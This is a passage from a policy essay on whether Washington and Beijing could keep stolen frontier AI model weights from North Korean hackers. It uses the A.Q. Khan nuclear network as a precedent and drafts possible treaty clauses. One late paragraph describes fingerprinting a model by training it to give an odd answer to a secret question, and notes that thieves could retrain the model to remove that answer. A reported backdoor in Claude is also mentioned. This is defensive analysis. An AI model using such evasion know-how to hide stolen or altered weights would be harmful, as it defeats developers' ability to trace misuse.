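Jones, in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*, attributes most of North Korea's 3.5 per cent growth in 2025 to weapons production for Russia and trade with China. Losing either patron would hurt, but a Chinese embargo would be far more serious than a Russian one, because Russia pays for the arms industry while China supplies the rest of the economy. It is less clear that Beijing would use that power over a stolen AI model. Patricia Kim of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, doubted that Xi would feel compelled to press Kim Jong Un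 even to meet Trump, according to AsiaOne's *Hosting Kim for first state visit, Xi urges deeper China-North Korea ties* (2026). Meeting Trump would be a much smaller favour than giving up stolen weights.

### Would a deal between Washington and Beijing be enough?

If every copy of the weights were still in Shenyang, Chinese police could seize them without Moscow's help. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could then work, provided the police acted within hours.

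A second raid in China would probably work less well than the first, because North Korea could by then have moved its most valuable operations to Vladivostok, where it already has an IT team and Russia's cable would connect them to Pyongyang. China could not search a Russian data centre. It could still arrest brokers and expel programmers on its own territory, which would help because most of North Korea's overseas IT workers are there.

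If the model weights had already reached Pyongyang or Moscow, Washington and Beijing would have to rely on pressure. China could punish Kim for keeping his copy, but he could hide one and claim he had deleted it. If Russia also had a copy, North Korea could get the model back even after deleting its own.

A deal between Washington and Beijing alone could make China a worse base for North Korean hackers, but it could not reliably keep a stolen model from North Korea. Russia would also have to refuse, at a minimum, to host the hackers or run the model. Moscow has little reason to agree while it is fighting in Ukraine with North Korean shells. Moscow might be more willing after the war, but Kim would then have more reason to offer it stolen weights.

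## Patrons that tolerated nuclear proliferation: the A.Q. Khan network and its lessons

In the 1970s a Pakistani metallurgist named Abdul Qadeer Khan copied secret uranium-enrichment designs at a Dutch company. He used them to help Pakistan build a nuclear bomb, then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had two patrons for much of that time, China and the United States, just as North Korea has had China and Russia since its 2024 treaty with Russia. China helped Pakistan make the bomb, and the United States kept paying Pakistan while Pakistan was building it.

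### A theft in the Netherlands

A centrifuge is a slim cylinder that spins uranium gas fast enough to separate the slightly lighter atoms needed for a chain reaction. One machine separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them. Uranium enriched to a few per cent can fuel a power station, and at about 90 per cent it can make a bomb.

In May 1972 Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium developing advanced centrifuges. He was supposed to see only low-level secrets, but over three and a half years he got access to top-secret files on every part of the process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions and lost his job. In December 1975 Khan took copied designs to Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and resigned by post.

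Pakistan could not make most of the parts, so Khan bought them from companies associated with Urenco, at first through Pakistani embassies. Western governments became alarmed in 1978, after a British company sold Pakistan electronic equipment used in enrichment. The Dutch could not prove the theft. In 1983 a court tried Khan in his absence and convicted him of seeking secret information by letter, but the conviction was overturned because he had never received a proper summons.

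### What China gave Pakistan

According to Khan, a Pakistani military plane left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 carrying a bomb blueprint and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009) adds that Mao Zedong and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had approved the wider deal years earlier.

Khan wrote this after his disgrace, when he had reason to show that governments had done what he did. But other evidence supports his account. A 1983 State Department report concluded that China had helped Pakistan produce bomb fuel and possibly design a weapon, according to the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). Twenty years after that report, inspectors in Libya found plans from Khan's network for a warhead China had tested in 1966.

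China and Pakistan shared an enemy in India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974. American diplomats repeatedly asked Chinese officials about the bomb programme and got denials or evasions. Physics Today reports that Washington confronted Beijing privately about the uranium but never raised it publicly or directly sanctioned China for it. The Reagan administration wanted China's help against the Soviet Union and hoped to sell it nuclear reactors.

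China's wish for those reactors eventually gave Washington some influence. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let American companies sell reactors until a president certified that China was not helping others build bombs. No president did so until 1997. In the meantime, China joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992. In 1996, after Washington complained about the sale of ring magnets, a centrifuge part, to Pakistan, China promised not to assist nuclear plants closed to international inspectors.

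The National Security Archive (2004) also describes how, soon after the certification, American intelligence found signs that Chinese companies were trying to sell equipment for Iran's and Pakistan's nuclear programmes. Washington apparently told Beijing, which took steps to stop the sales. This is a better precedent for quiet cooperation than the 2024 tip about North Korean IT teams, but Beijing was disciplining its own companies, and it had reactor imports to lose.

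### Washington's yearly certificates

The Symington Amendment of 1976 was meant to stop the United States from paying for a client's nuclear programme. It banned aid to countries outside the Nonproliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. President Jimmy Carter applied it to Pakistan in April 1979, after the discovery of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to pass supplies to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration and Congress agreed on a waiver, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon.

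In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq. Walters told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about the activities of Pakistani agents, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Walters reported that if Zia did know about the programme, he was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

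In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. This was much looser than the Symington Amendment, because Pakistan could enrich uranium and make every part of a bomb as long as the president could say that the parts had not been assembled. Zia had separately promised Reagan not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent. When an American official told him in August 1987 that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent, Zia laughed off the charge and said the Americans would have to accept his word.

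A criminal case that year made the programme harder to ignore. Customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium and a very strong steel used in centrifuges. Another law, the Solarz Amendment, required Washington to end aid to any country whose government or its agents illegally sought nuclear goods in the United States. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, wanted Reagan to apply it.

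A jury convicted Pervez on 17 December 1987, the same day Reagan certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device and argued that aid was the best way to dissuade it from getting one. Twelve days later, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the buying network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding". In January, Reagan applied the Solarz Amendment and immediately waived it, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

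A lot of money depended on these decisions. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) describes a $3.2 billion aid programme that began in 1982 and another worth about $4 billion for 1988 to 1993. Aid stopped for six weeks that winter. MERIP says Congress accepted the certification because talks on Afghanistan had reached a sensitive stage, not because it was confident that Pakistan had slowed its programme.

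American officials also had to consider what Pakistan would do if they ended aid. In 1986 British and Australian diplomats suggested that Pakistan would then seek its own settlement over Afghanistan, presumably with Moscow. Beijing has a similar worry about what Kim would do without Chinese support.

The Soviet army left Afghanistan in 1989. The next year President George H.W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and aid stopped. The change was partly a response to intelligence, since American agencies had by then agreed that Pakistan had made several bomb cores. But Washington had known about the weapons-grade uranium for at least three years, and it was freer to act once it no longer needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. The cut-off came too late to stop Pakistan, which held its first nuclear tests in May 1998, two weeks after India tested again.

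### Khan's customers

Khan began supplying Iran in 1987, while Washington was still arguing about what he was buying. The CIA heard about the sales in 1989. Robert Einhorn, who read the reports when he joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991, told the Los Angeles Times that officials thought Khan's frequent travel was probably for imports, not exports.

In 1997 Khan agreed to sell Libya a complete bomb-making factory for about $100 million. The same year he suggested to an audience in Damascus that Syria should have nuclear weapons, but the audience responded coldly.

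Khan's deal with North Korea seems to have been barter. In late 1998 American intelligence found evidence that he was trading enrichment technology for missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead to India. The scholar Hassan Abbas believes that Pakistan's army supervised the shipment of centrifuges, according to South Asian Voices' *Pakistan's Nuclear History*. If he is right, two governments were exchanging technology that neither could buy openly. Kim might trade stolen AI model weights in the same way.

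In January 1999, Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to end the trade with North Korea. Sharif replied that Pakistan bought only conventional military equipment from North Korea. Pakistani officials later complained that the American warnings were too vague to act on. The United States also had less to threaten Pakistan with than in the 1980s, because it had already cut off most aid.

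By April 2000, British and American intelligence knew that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. They kept watching instead of acting because spies did not want to expose their sources, and some officials hoped to find the whole network before breaking it up. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

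Around the end of that year, Khan's network delivered the Chinese warhead plans to Libya. Its members had realised that someone was watching them, and from the summer of 2002 they shredded papers and deleted emails. "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time," Einhorn said.

### The BBC China and Khan's confession

In October 2003 the German-owned ship BBC China passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya. American and British agents had followed its cargo from a factory in Malaysia to Dubai. According to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, German officials contacted the shipping company, and an American warship escorted the vessel to port. Investigators in the Italian port of Taranto found several thousand centrifuge components. The manifest listed them as used machine parts, according to Bush's (2004) *Remarks at the National Defense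 University*.

Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons. American officials credited the seizure, but it was probably not the only cause. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, wanted relief from economic sanctions, and one of his sons had approached British intelligence in March.

Before the announcement, American officials took the Libyan evidence to Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. He could no longer easily deny the exports, since Libya was about to hand over equipment that pointed to Khan. On 4 February 2004 Khan admitted on television that he had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Musharraf pardoned him shortly afterwards because Khan was a national hero and Musharraf's position was weak, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

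Pakistan put Khan under house arrest but would not let outside investigators question him. Congress meanwhile approved $3 billion in economic and military aid to Pakistan over five years. The United States had accepted a very light punishment in exchange for an end to the exports.

The United States acted against the Khan network about 14 years after the CIA first heard of its sales to Iran, and three and a half years after the agency had good evidence of a customer in the Middle East. Bush administration officials said the wait let them gather enough proof to win over Gaddafi. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, disagreed because Iran had got centrifuges in the meantime and nobody knew what North Korea had. The officials have a point about Libya, but Libya received the warhead plans while they waited.

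### Do great powers stop proliferation or tolerate it?

Khan's case was one of several in which a patron tolerated proliferation. The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the term "sheltered pursuit" for a weaker state building nuclear weapons under a patron's protection. In a review of Narang's book *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer (2024) lists Israel and Pakistan under American protection and North Korea under Chinese protection. Each patron could have stopped its client but wanted something else more. China could tolerate a nuclear North Korea that kept American and South Korean forces at bay.

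Other scholars think this picture leaves out how hard the great powers have worked to limit the spread of the bomb. In a 2015 article, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a mathematical model and archival documents to argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded against new nuclear states, including their own allies. Maddux and Macdonald (2017) explain in *Article Review Forum 68* that, in the model, most countries willingly give up the bomb if they expect their neighbours to do the same. The superpowers then have to coerce only the few that still want it, and they do this together so that neither can take advantage of the other's restraint.

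Gavin (2015) makes a similar argument from history in *To Stem the Tide*, writing that the superpowers shared intelligence on would-be nuclear states and drafted the Nonproliferation Treaty together. The United States even asked the Soviet Union to join it in attacking China's early nuclear programme. Washington threatened West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan with isolation if they built bombs, and offered them protection if they did not.

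These three were also clients, and none of them acquired nuclear weapons. But West Germany and South Korea had American troops on their soil, and none of the three was helping to fight a war that mattered as much to Washington as Afghanistan did.

Gavin thinks Washington's main motive was to keep its freedom to use force around the world, because even a weak country with nuclear weapons can deter an American attack. Matthew Kroenig (2010) starts from the same idea in *Exporting the Bomb* but reaches a less hopeful conclusion. He argues that a nuclear weapon mostly limits countries strong enough to invade its owner. Countries that could never invade have little to lose, and they may gain if the weapon constrains a stronger rival, so they are more likely to help a country that shares an enemy with them get nuclear weapons. France helped Israel in this way from 1959 to 1965, and China helped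 Pakistan against India.

Gavin and Kroenig mostly agree about motives but differ over how many powers today share the American one. Kroenig wrote in 2010 that Russia and China were less worried than the United States about a nuclear Iran because neither could project much power there. But China could send an army across its border into North Korea. That may help explain why Beijing voted for sanctions after the nuclear tests, although it did not use enough pressure to end the programme.

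Scholars also dispute whether Washington set aside its nonproliferation goals in Pakistan. In *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) challenge the common view that it did little about friendly nuclear states. They argue that when it could not prevent a client from building a bomb, it tried to stop the client from testing or openly deploying one. Hal Brands, a reviewer in the forum, thinks they may overstate the case. He quotes Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, who said of American objections to Pakistan's programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, concludes that both superpowers put Cold War strategy ahead of nonproliferation when the two clashed.

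Both sides can be right about Pakistan. Zia broke his promise on enrichment, but Pakistan did not test a bomb while testing would have put American aid at risk. Washington had some success in limiting activities that anyone could see, such as tests, but much less with those Pakistan could hide, such as enrichment.

Together, the cases support the sceptics' view that patrons, both democratic and communist, often tolerate a client's dangerous technology. Patrons tend to stop tolerating it when the client's exports threaten them or become too public to deny, and in the Khan case it took both. They can also stop when they no longer need the client, as in 1990. In any of these situations, the patron may still be slow to respond.

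Rivals sometimes agree about a proliferation threat. In September 2005 Vladimir Putin told President George W. Bush that the uranium found in Iranian centrifuges came from Pakistan, according to IANS's *Putin warned Bush of Pakistan-linked nuclear leaks*. But Pakistan was an American partner, so Putin risked little by complaining. The North Korean case would test whether Russia and China can be as frank about a partner of their own.

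### How far the comparison holds for weights

Khan's stolen designs and a stolen AI model are both information that thieves can easily copy, but a buyer must take different steps to use each.

| | Centrifuge designs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What else the user needs | About a million parts for Libya's planned plant, plus uranium | As few as 8 or 16 advanced chips for one copy of a trillion-parameter model, plus engineers |
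| Time before it is useful | Years | Possibly days or weeks |
| How long it stays useful | Decades | Often only months before free models catch up |
| What outsiders might notice | Purchases, shipments and large buildings | One large file transfer or a small chip purchase |
| What police can recover | Machinery, but perhaps not every drawing | Every copy, but only before the thieves spread them |

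RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* estimates that a plant with 10,000 centrifuges needs a million parts, or about a hundred for each machine. Libya still had no working plant six years after it made its deal with the Khan network. The cargo seized from the ship *BBC China* was the fourth shipment from the network's Malaysian factory, so the authorities missed at least three and still had time to stop the project. A fourth copy of a stolen AI model would be no easier to stop than the first, and seizing it would achieve almost nothing because the earlier copies would still work.

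The warhead plans are a closer match for AI model weights because they could be copied. The Libyans handed them over in two plastic shopping bags, and investigators could not establish whether Khan's network had sold other copies. A buyer of the plans would still have needed bomb fuel to use them, while a buyer of weights could rent the necessary hardware.

Running an AI model for a large hacking force would take a few hundred chips, and governments could try to block those purchases as they tried to block Khan's. But a smuggler could hide a few dozen servers much more easily than a centrifuge plant.

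A stolen model also loses its value much faster than a stolen centrifuge design. The warhead in Libya's plans was almost forty years old, yet two specialists who examined the plans in 2005 considered them an excellent starting point. If intelligence agencies watched a stolen model for three and a half years, as they watched Khan after April 2000, free models would probably overtake it in that time. The damage would come in the first few months, when agencies would be most tempted to keep watching and protect their sources.

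Patrons of nuclear clients could also foresee the dangers more clearly than Beijing could foresee what North Korea might do with an AI model. In 1979 American officials discussed signs that Israel was considering an attack on Pakistan's nuclear sites, and by the mid-1980s they worried that India would strike first (Burr 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*). Washington still continued its aid to Pakistan. Uncertain harm is easier to ignore, so if a known risk of nuclear war did not make Washington cut off Pakistan, a vague warning about AI would be unlikely to make China punish Kim.

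Under Kroenig's theory, China has another reason to wait. A nuclear weapon can deter a Chinese invasion of North Korea, but a stolen AI model probably can't, so the model would reduce Beijing's power less than a weapon does. If Kim used the model mainly against American companies, China's rival would bear most of the burden. The theory fits less well if the model is very good at hacking, because a weak country could then attack a strong one without an army.

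The BBC China case gives Washington one more option. Pakistan was a difficult place to spy on, but Khan's Libyan contract was so large that he moved production to Malaysia and shipping to Dubai. American and British agents could follow him more easily there, and they stopped the cargo without Pakistan's permission. If North Korea ran a stolen model on rented servers in a third country, Washington could ask that country's government to seize the servers and would not need Beijing's help. The operators in Shenyang would lose access to the model unless they had kept a copy elsewhere.

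## Whether an AI security agreement would cover North Korea

If the United States and China agreed in advance how to respond to the theft of model weights, they would not have to negotiate while North Korean hackers in Shenyang were copying the files. The two governments have been discussing AI since May 2026, and American officials say one aim is to keep powerful models from "non-state actors". But North Korea is a state, so an agreement in those terms might not cover its hackers.

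### Neither a terrorist group nor a likely signatory

Governments can promise to keep a dangerous technology from terrorists and criminals, or promise one another not to misuse it themselves. Both kinds of promise could fail to cover North Korea.

The best-known commitment about terrorists and criminals is Resolution 1540, which the Security Council passed unanimously in April 2004, less than three months after A.Q. Khan's televised confession. It forbids UN members from helping non-state actors obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also pass laws against such activity and guard their weapons-related materials.

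A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The word "lawful" lets the resolution cover officials who sell secrets on their own account, as Pakistan's government said Khan had. North Korea's hackers are harder to include, because a member of the Reconnaissance General Bureau who steals on orders is acting for the state. An American lawyer might argue that the definition covers them because robbing foreign companies isn't lawful. But that reading would also cover Chinese and American spies who break foreign laws, so neither government is likely to accept it.

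A treaty between rivals has a different gap because it binds only the countries that accept it. North Korea has no part in the AI talks and little reason to join an agreement against activities it relies on for income. Even if it signed, it might not keep to the agreement. It joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The operators in Shenyang would probably be posing as private programmers. If Beijing wanted to act, police could accept the cover story and treat them as ordinary criminals, without mentioning Pyongyang. If Beijing preferred not to act, it could argue that a clause on non-state actors did not apply because the FBI itself had blamed a government.

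The United States also lists North Korea as a state sponsor of terrorism. It first did so in 1988, after North Korean agents blew up a South Korean airliner and killed 115 people. It took the country off the list in 2008 to keep nuclear talks going and put it back in November 2017, citing assassinations abroad.

The American list of state sponsors of terrorism has no force in international law. The Security Council has lists of terrorists and of people under its sanctions, but none of states that sponsor terrorism. China and Russia reject unilateral American sanctions, and North Korea's removal from the list in 2008 lets them argue that Washington changes it to suit its diplomacy. Iran, another partner of both countries, has been on the list since 1984. If an AI agreement covered "terrorists and their state sponsors" as Washington defines them, Beijing would be letting the United States decide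 which of China's partners count as sponsors of terrorism.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the US and China would set up a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to a transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that officials were worried criminals or terrorists would use Claude Mythos to disrupt the financial system. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor.

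The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit did not mention AI. China's foreign ministry announced a few days later that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Their only previous official AI talks, in May 2024, had produced no joint statement.

Chinese experts also like starting with non-state actors. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls misuse of AI by such actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". In July the chair of a Chinese government-backed AI conference in Shanghai had called for cooperation against abuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. This wording is appealing because neither power has to abandon a friendly state. Xiao suggests dividing the agenda into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and risks to society as a whole, but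 a theft by North Korea fits none of these categories well.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Four days later Trump received Xi at the White House. Hours before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", Stan reports. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

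Each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account.

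| Official text | On AI | On North Korea | On Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, May | Nothing | A shared goal of removing its nuclear weapons | Must not have a nuclear weapon |
| Chinese, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | Nothing | Should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons |
| American, September | The same dialogue and channel | The leaders discussed it; no details | Must never have a nuclear weapon |
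| Chinese, November | Guard against security risks; keep AI under human control | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the passages on AI mentions stolen model weights, non-state actors or a third country. The entries on Iran show that Beijing will sometimes endorse a demand on a partner. The American texts became vaguer about North Korea between May and September.

Non-state actors appear mainly in Bessent's own descriptions of the talks. In October he said the talks had covered such groups' use of AI for cyber or biological threats, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). In a speech on 10 November he described a direct channel for "serious incidents" and an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen he said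 the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

According to the September lists, a further round of the AI dialogue was scheduled for November. It is not clear from the Chinese account of Shenzhen whether that round took place.

### An existing quarrel over "AI theft"

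American officials already accuse China of theft over distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The weights stay on the rival's servers.

Distillation needs much less data than copying the weights. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about four bytes a token:

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 4 gigabytes

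The answers take up 1/250 as much space as the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples and leave the company as ordinary customer traffic, so limits on outgoing data would do little to stop them. A model trained on the answers gains some of the original's abilities but is not a copy of it.

The argument worsened after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Xiao describes a debate in Washington over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, followed by Bessent's threat of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also mentions accusations of AI theft as background to the alert system talks.

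Chinese officials also have suspicions. A national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

If an agreement defined theft to include distillation, Beijing would be condemning some of its own leading companies by signing. If it covered only the copying of weights, China could sign more easily, and the agreement would still cover the Shenyang case. American companies might object that Washington had given up on distillation, but Washington could pursue that issue separately. The two governments have set disputes aside before. They kept chip export controls out of the September AI talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

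Separate disputes can still damage dialogue between the two governments. Xiao had advised both to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The meeting went ahead, but the dispute over chips remained (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

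### Four clauses the two governments could write

Neither government has published a draft clause on stolen weights. The wordings below are illustrations of what they might agree.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| No help for non-state actors | Each party will refuse to help non-state actors obtain or use stolen frontier weights, and will make it a crime for them to hold such weights. |
| Duty over territory | Each party will stop anyone from using its territory to steal frontier weights, or to store or run stolen ones. |
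| Notice | A party that learns of a theft of frontier weights will tell the other within 24 hours. |
| No use or receipt | Neither party will obtain, use or pass on frontier weights stolen from the other's developers. |

### No help for non-state actors

If everyone accepted that the Shenyang operators worked for North Korea, the clause on non-state actors would not cover them, but it would cover some of the private businesses they used. A Chinese company that knowingly stored the stolen weights on its servers would be a non-state actor holding them, and police could charge its managers. A landlord who only rented out the flat would be harder to charge, because he would be helping a state.

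American officials could easily check whether China had passed the necessary law, since laws are public, but they would have more trouble finding out whether police enforced it. China already bans cryptocurrency trading, but it is not publicly known to have arrested the brokers Washington named.

China would risk very little by agreeing to this clause. It voted for the same kind of rule in Resolution 1540, and its leaders already talk about preventing the misuse of AI. The clause is therefore the easiest of the four to negotiate. It is also the least useful against North Korea, though it could still help if a criminal gang stole a model.

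### A duty over territory

A duty covering "anyone" on a state's territory would apply to the Shenyang operators, whoever they worked for. China's duty would end if they moved to Pyongyang or Vladivostok, but while they were in Shenyang, Washington could cite a specific obligation when asking Chinese police to raid the flat.

China has accepted weaker versions of this idea. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. That September, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed to cooperate, within their own laws, with requests to investigate cybercrime from their territory. The agreement has not led to any publicly known arrest in China of a North Korean for hacking a foreign company.

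A new promise would need a deadline to be worth much more than those. Suppose the stolen model is on a computer in Shenyang and the thieves start sending it abroad. Police can stop them before they finish only if

n + p < 8S / r

where n is the time before Washington notices and tells Beijing, p is the time police take to reach the computer, and 8S / r is the transfer time, as before. At 100 megabits per second that is about 22 hours for a one-terabyte model. A 12-hour deadline for police would then work if the American warning came within about ten hours. At one gigabit per second the thieves would need only 2.2 hours, and no realistic deadline would be short enough.

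American investigators could see whether a server had gone offline, but not whether Chinese police had found every disk. China could let them question the operators or examine the machines, but it probably wouldn't, because that would mean handing a partner's intelligence officers to the FBI.

This clause would be the hardest of the four for Beijing to accept. Beijing would have to act against Kim's agents on a timetable, though it has so far preferred to choose when to act. It would also expect Washington to use the clause against Chinese hackers. The duty would bind the United States too. If North Koreans used a laptop farm in Arizona to steal a closed Chinese model, the FBI would have to shut the farm down.

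The two police forces have some practice working together. According to the Chinese list of results from September, joint drug investigations had led to dozens of arrests in the two countries. In Shenzhen, Xi also praised cooperation against online fraud, which is fairly similar to what North Korea's IT workers do. But arresting North Korean hackers, unlike arresting drug dealers, would offend a government that Beijing has promised to defend.

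### Notice of a stolen model

The channel for AI incidents is the obvious place to report a theft. A notice clause would cover North Korea if it required governments to report a theft regardless of who committed it. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is currently unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

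Governments have agreed to such warnings before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war, and they didn't need to agree on who was responsible before giving notice.

A warning about stolen weights is harder to give than one about a nuclear accident, because the recipient could use it to steal the weights. If Washington told Beijing that a frontier model was on a server in Shenyang, Chinese intelligence could get there before the police and take a copy. Washington could limit this risk by first telling China only what the model could do and which software flaws it might exploit. Chinese banks could then prepare, and Beijing would know better what harm to expect. But Washington would eventually have to disclose the server's address so that Chinese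 police could search it.

Neither side could verify that the other had reported everything it knew. If Chinese police found a stolen American model and said nothing, Washington might never learn of it. Even an honest government could not report a theft that neither it nor its companies had noticed.

Receiving a warning would have little downside for China, though it would lose some deniability. When a reporter asked about the October 2026 theft from Binance, the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation. After a private warning, the ministry could still say this in public, but Chinese officials could not say it to their American counterparts.

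The person who receives the call must also be able to act on it. Bessent and He Lifeng, who have led the 2026 talks, do not run police forces. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that the dialogue still lacks a clear process and authority. Xiao suggests first designating emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. For a theft, those would have to include a contact at China's Ministry of Public Security and someone who can order an overnight search.

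A direct line may also go unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing might be just as reluctant to answer if it expected an accusation against Kim.

### A promise not to use or receive stolen weights

A promise not to use or receive stolen weights would bind China but not North Korea. North Korea could still steal a model and keep it, though it would lose China as a possible customer. The promise could also change how China responds to such a theft, by removing the temptation to keep a copy for itself.

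In the earlier comparison, China acts if H + W is greater than T + V, where V is the value of a copy to China. If China kept its promise, V would fall to zero. The same made-up scores then give these results:

| Stolen model | H + W | T + V without the promise | T + V with it | Does China act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 5 | 4 | No, either way |
| Cyber-capable, every copy in Shenyang | 12 | 9 | 4 | Yes, either way |
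| The same, but Beijing trusts Kim not to use it against China | 8 | 9 | 4 | Only with the promise |
| Cyber-capable, copies already in Pyongyang | 6 | 9 | 4 | Only with the promise |

The promise matters most in the third row, where Beijing is only moderately worried and every copy of the model can still be recovered. In the last row, the promise makes Beijing willing to act, but too late to recover the model.

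These results assume China would keep its word when nobody was watching. A developer can check a public AI service for a stolen model by training the original to give an odd answer to a secret question. If a Chinese service gives the same odd answer, someone has probably copied the weights. A distilled model probably wouldn't give it, because it learned only from the answers its developer collected from the original. But a thief might remove the odd answer by retraining the model, and the original developer can't test a model that an intelligence agency runs on a private network.

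The 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama shows how this could go wrong. They agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies compete. The security firm FireEye later found that Chinese break-ins had started to decline in 2014, before the agreement, and in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking it. The agreement covered only theft for commercial advantage, so a spy agency that stole an AI model for military use could say it had not broken it, and a clause on model weights would have to cover theft for any use.

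Chinese officials might fear being accused of using stolen weights whenever a Chinese company released an impressive model. They would also be giving up the chance to use stolen weights, which the United States, as the leader in AI, is less likely to want. The two governments could narrow the clause to weights stolen by a third party, so that they could still spy on each other but would have to refuse any stolen weights North Korea offered. This would be less principled but easier for both intelligence services to accept.

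Russia could still buy or borrow the model unless it made the same promise, which its 2024 treaty with North Korea would probably allow.

### Using the UN's own list

The clauses are hard to word because any language broad enough to cover North Korea's intelligence service tends to cover China's and America's too. A clause that applies to "anyone" includes all three services, and limiting it to "non-state actors" excludes them all.

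A middle option is for the agreement to cover non-state actors and organisations that the UN Security Council has sanctioned. In March 2016 the Council sanctioned the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which controls TraderTraitor; the Munitions Industry Department, which controls WaterPlum; and the atomic energy ministry, which controls the Mangyongdae IT teams. China and Russia voted for those listings, so they could accept them again without accepting the American terrorism list. The agreement would not have to name North Korea.

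Kim would understand the reference, and Beijing might refuse for that reason. But China could tell him that it was only repeating an obligation it had accepted ten years earlier, which would be easier to explain than a new American-drafted clause about his hackers.

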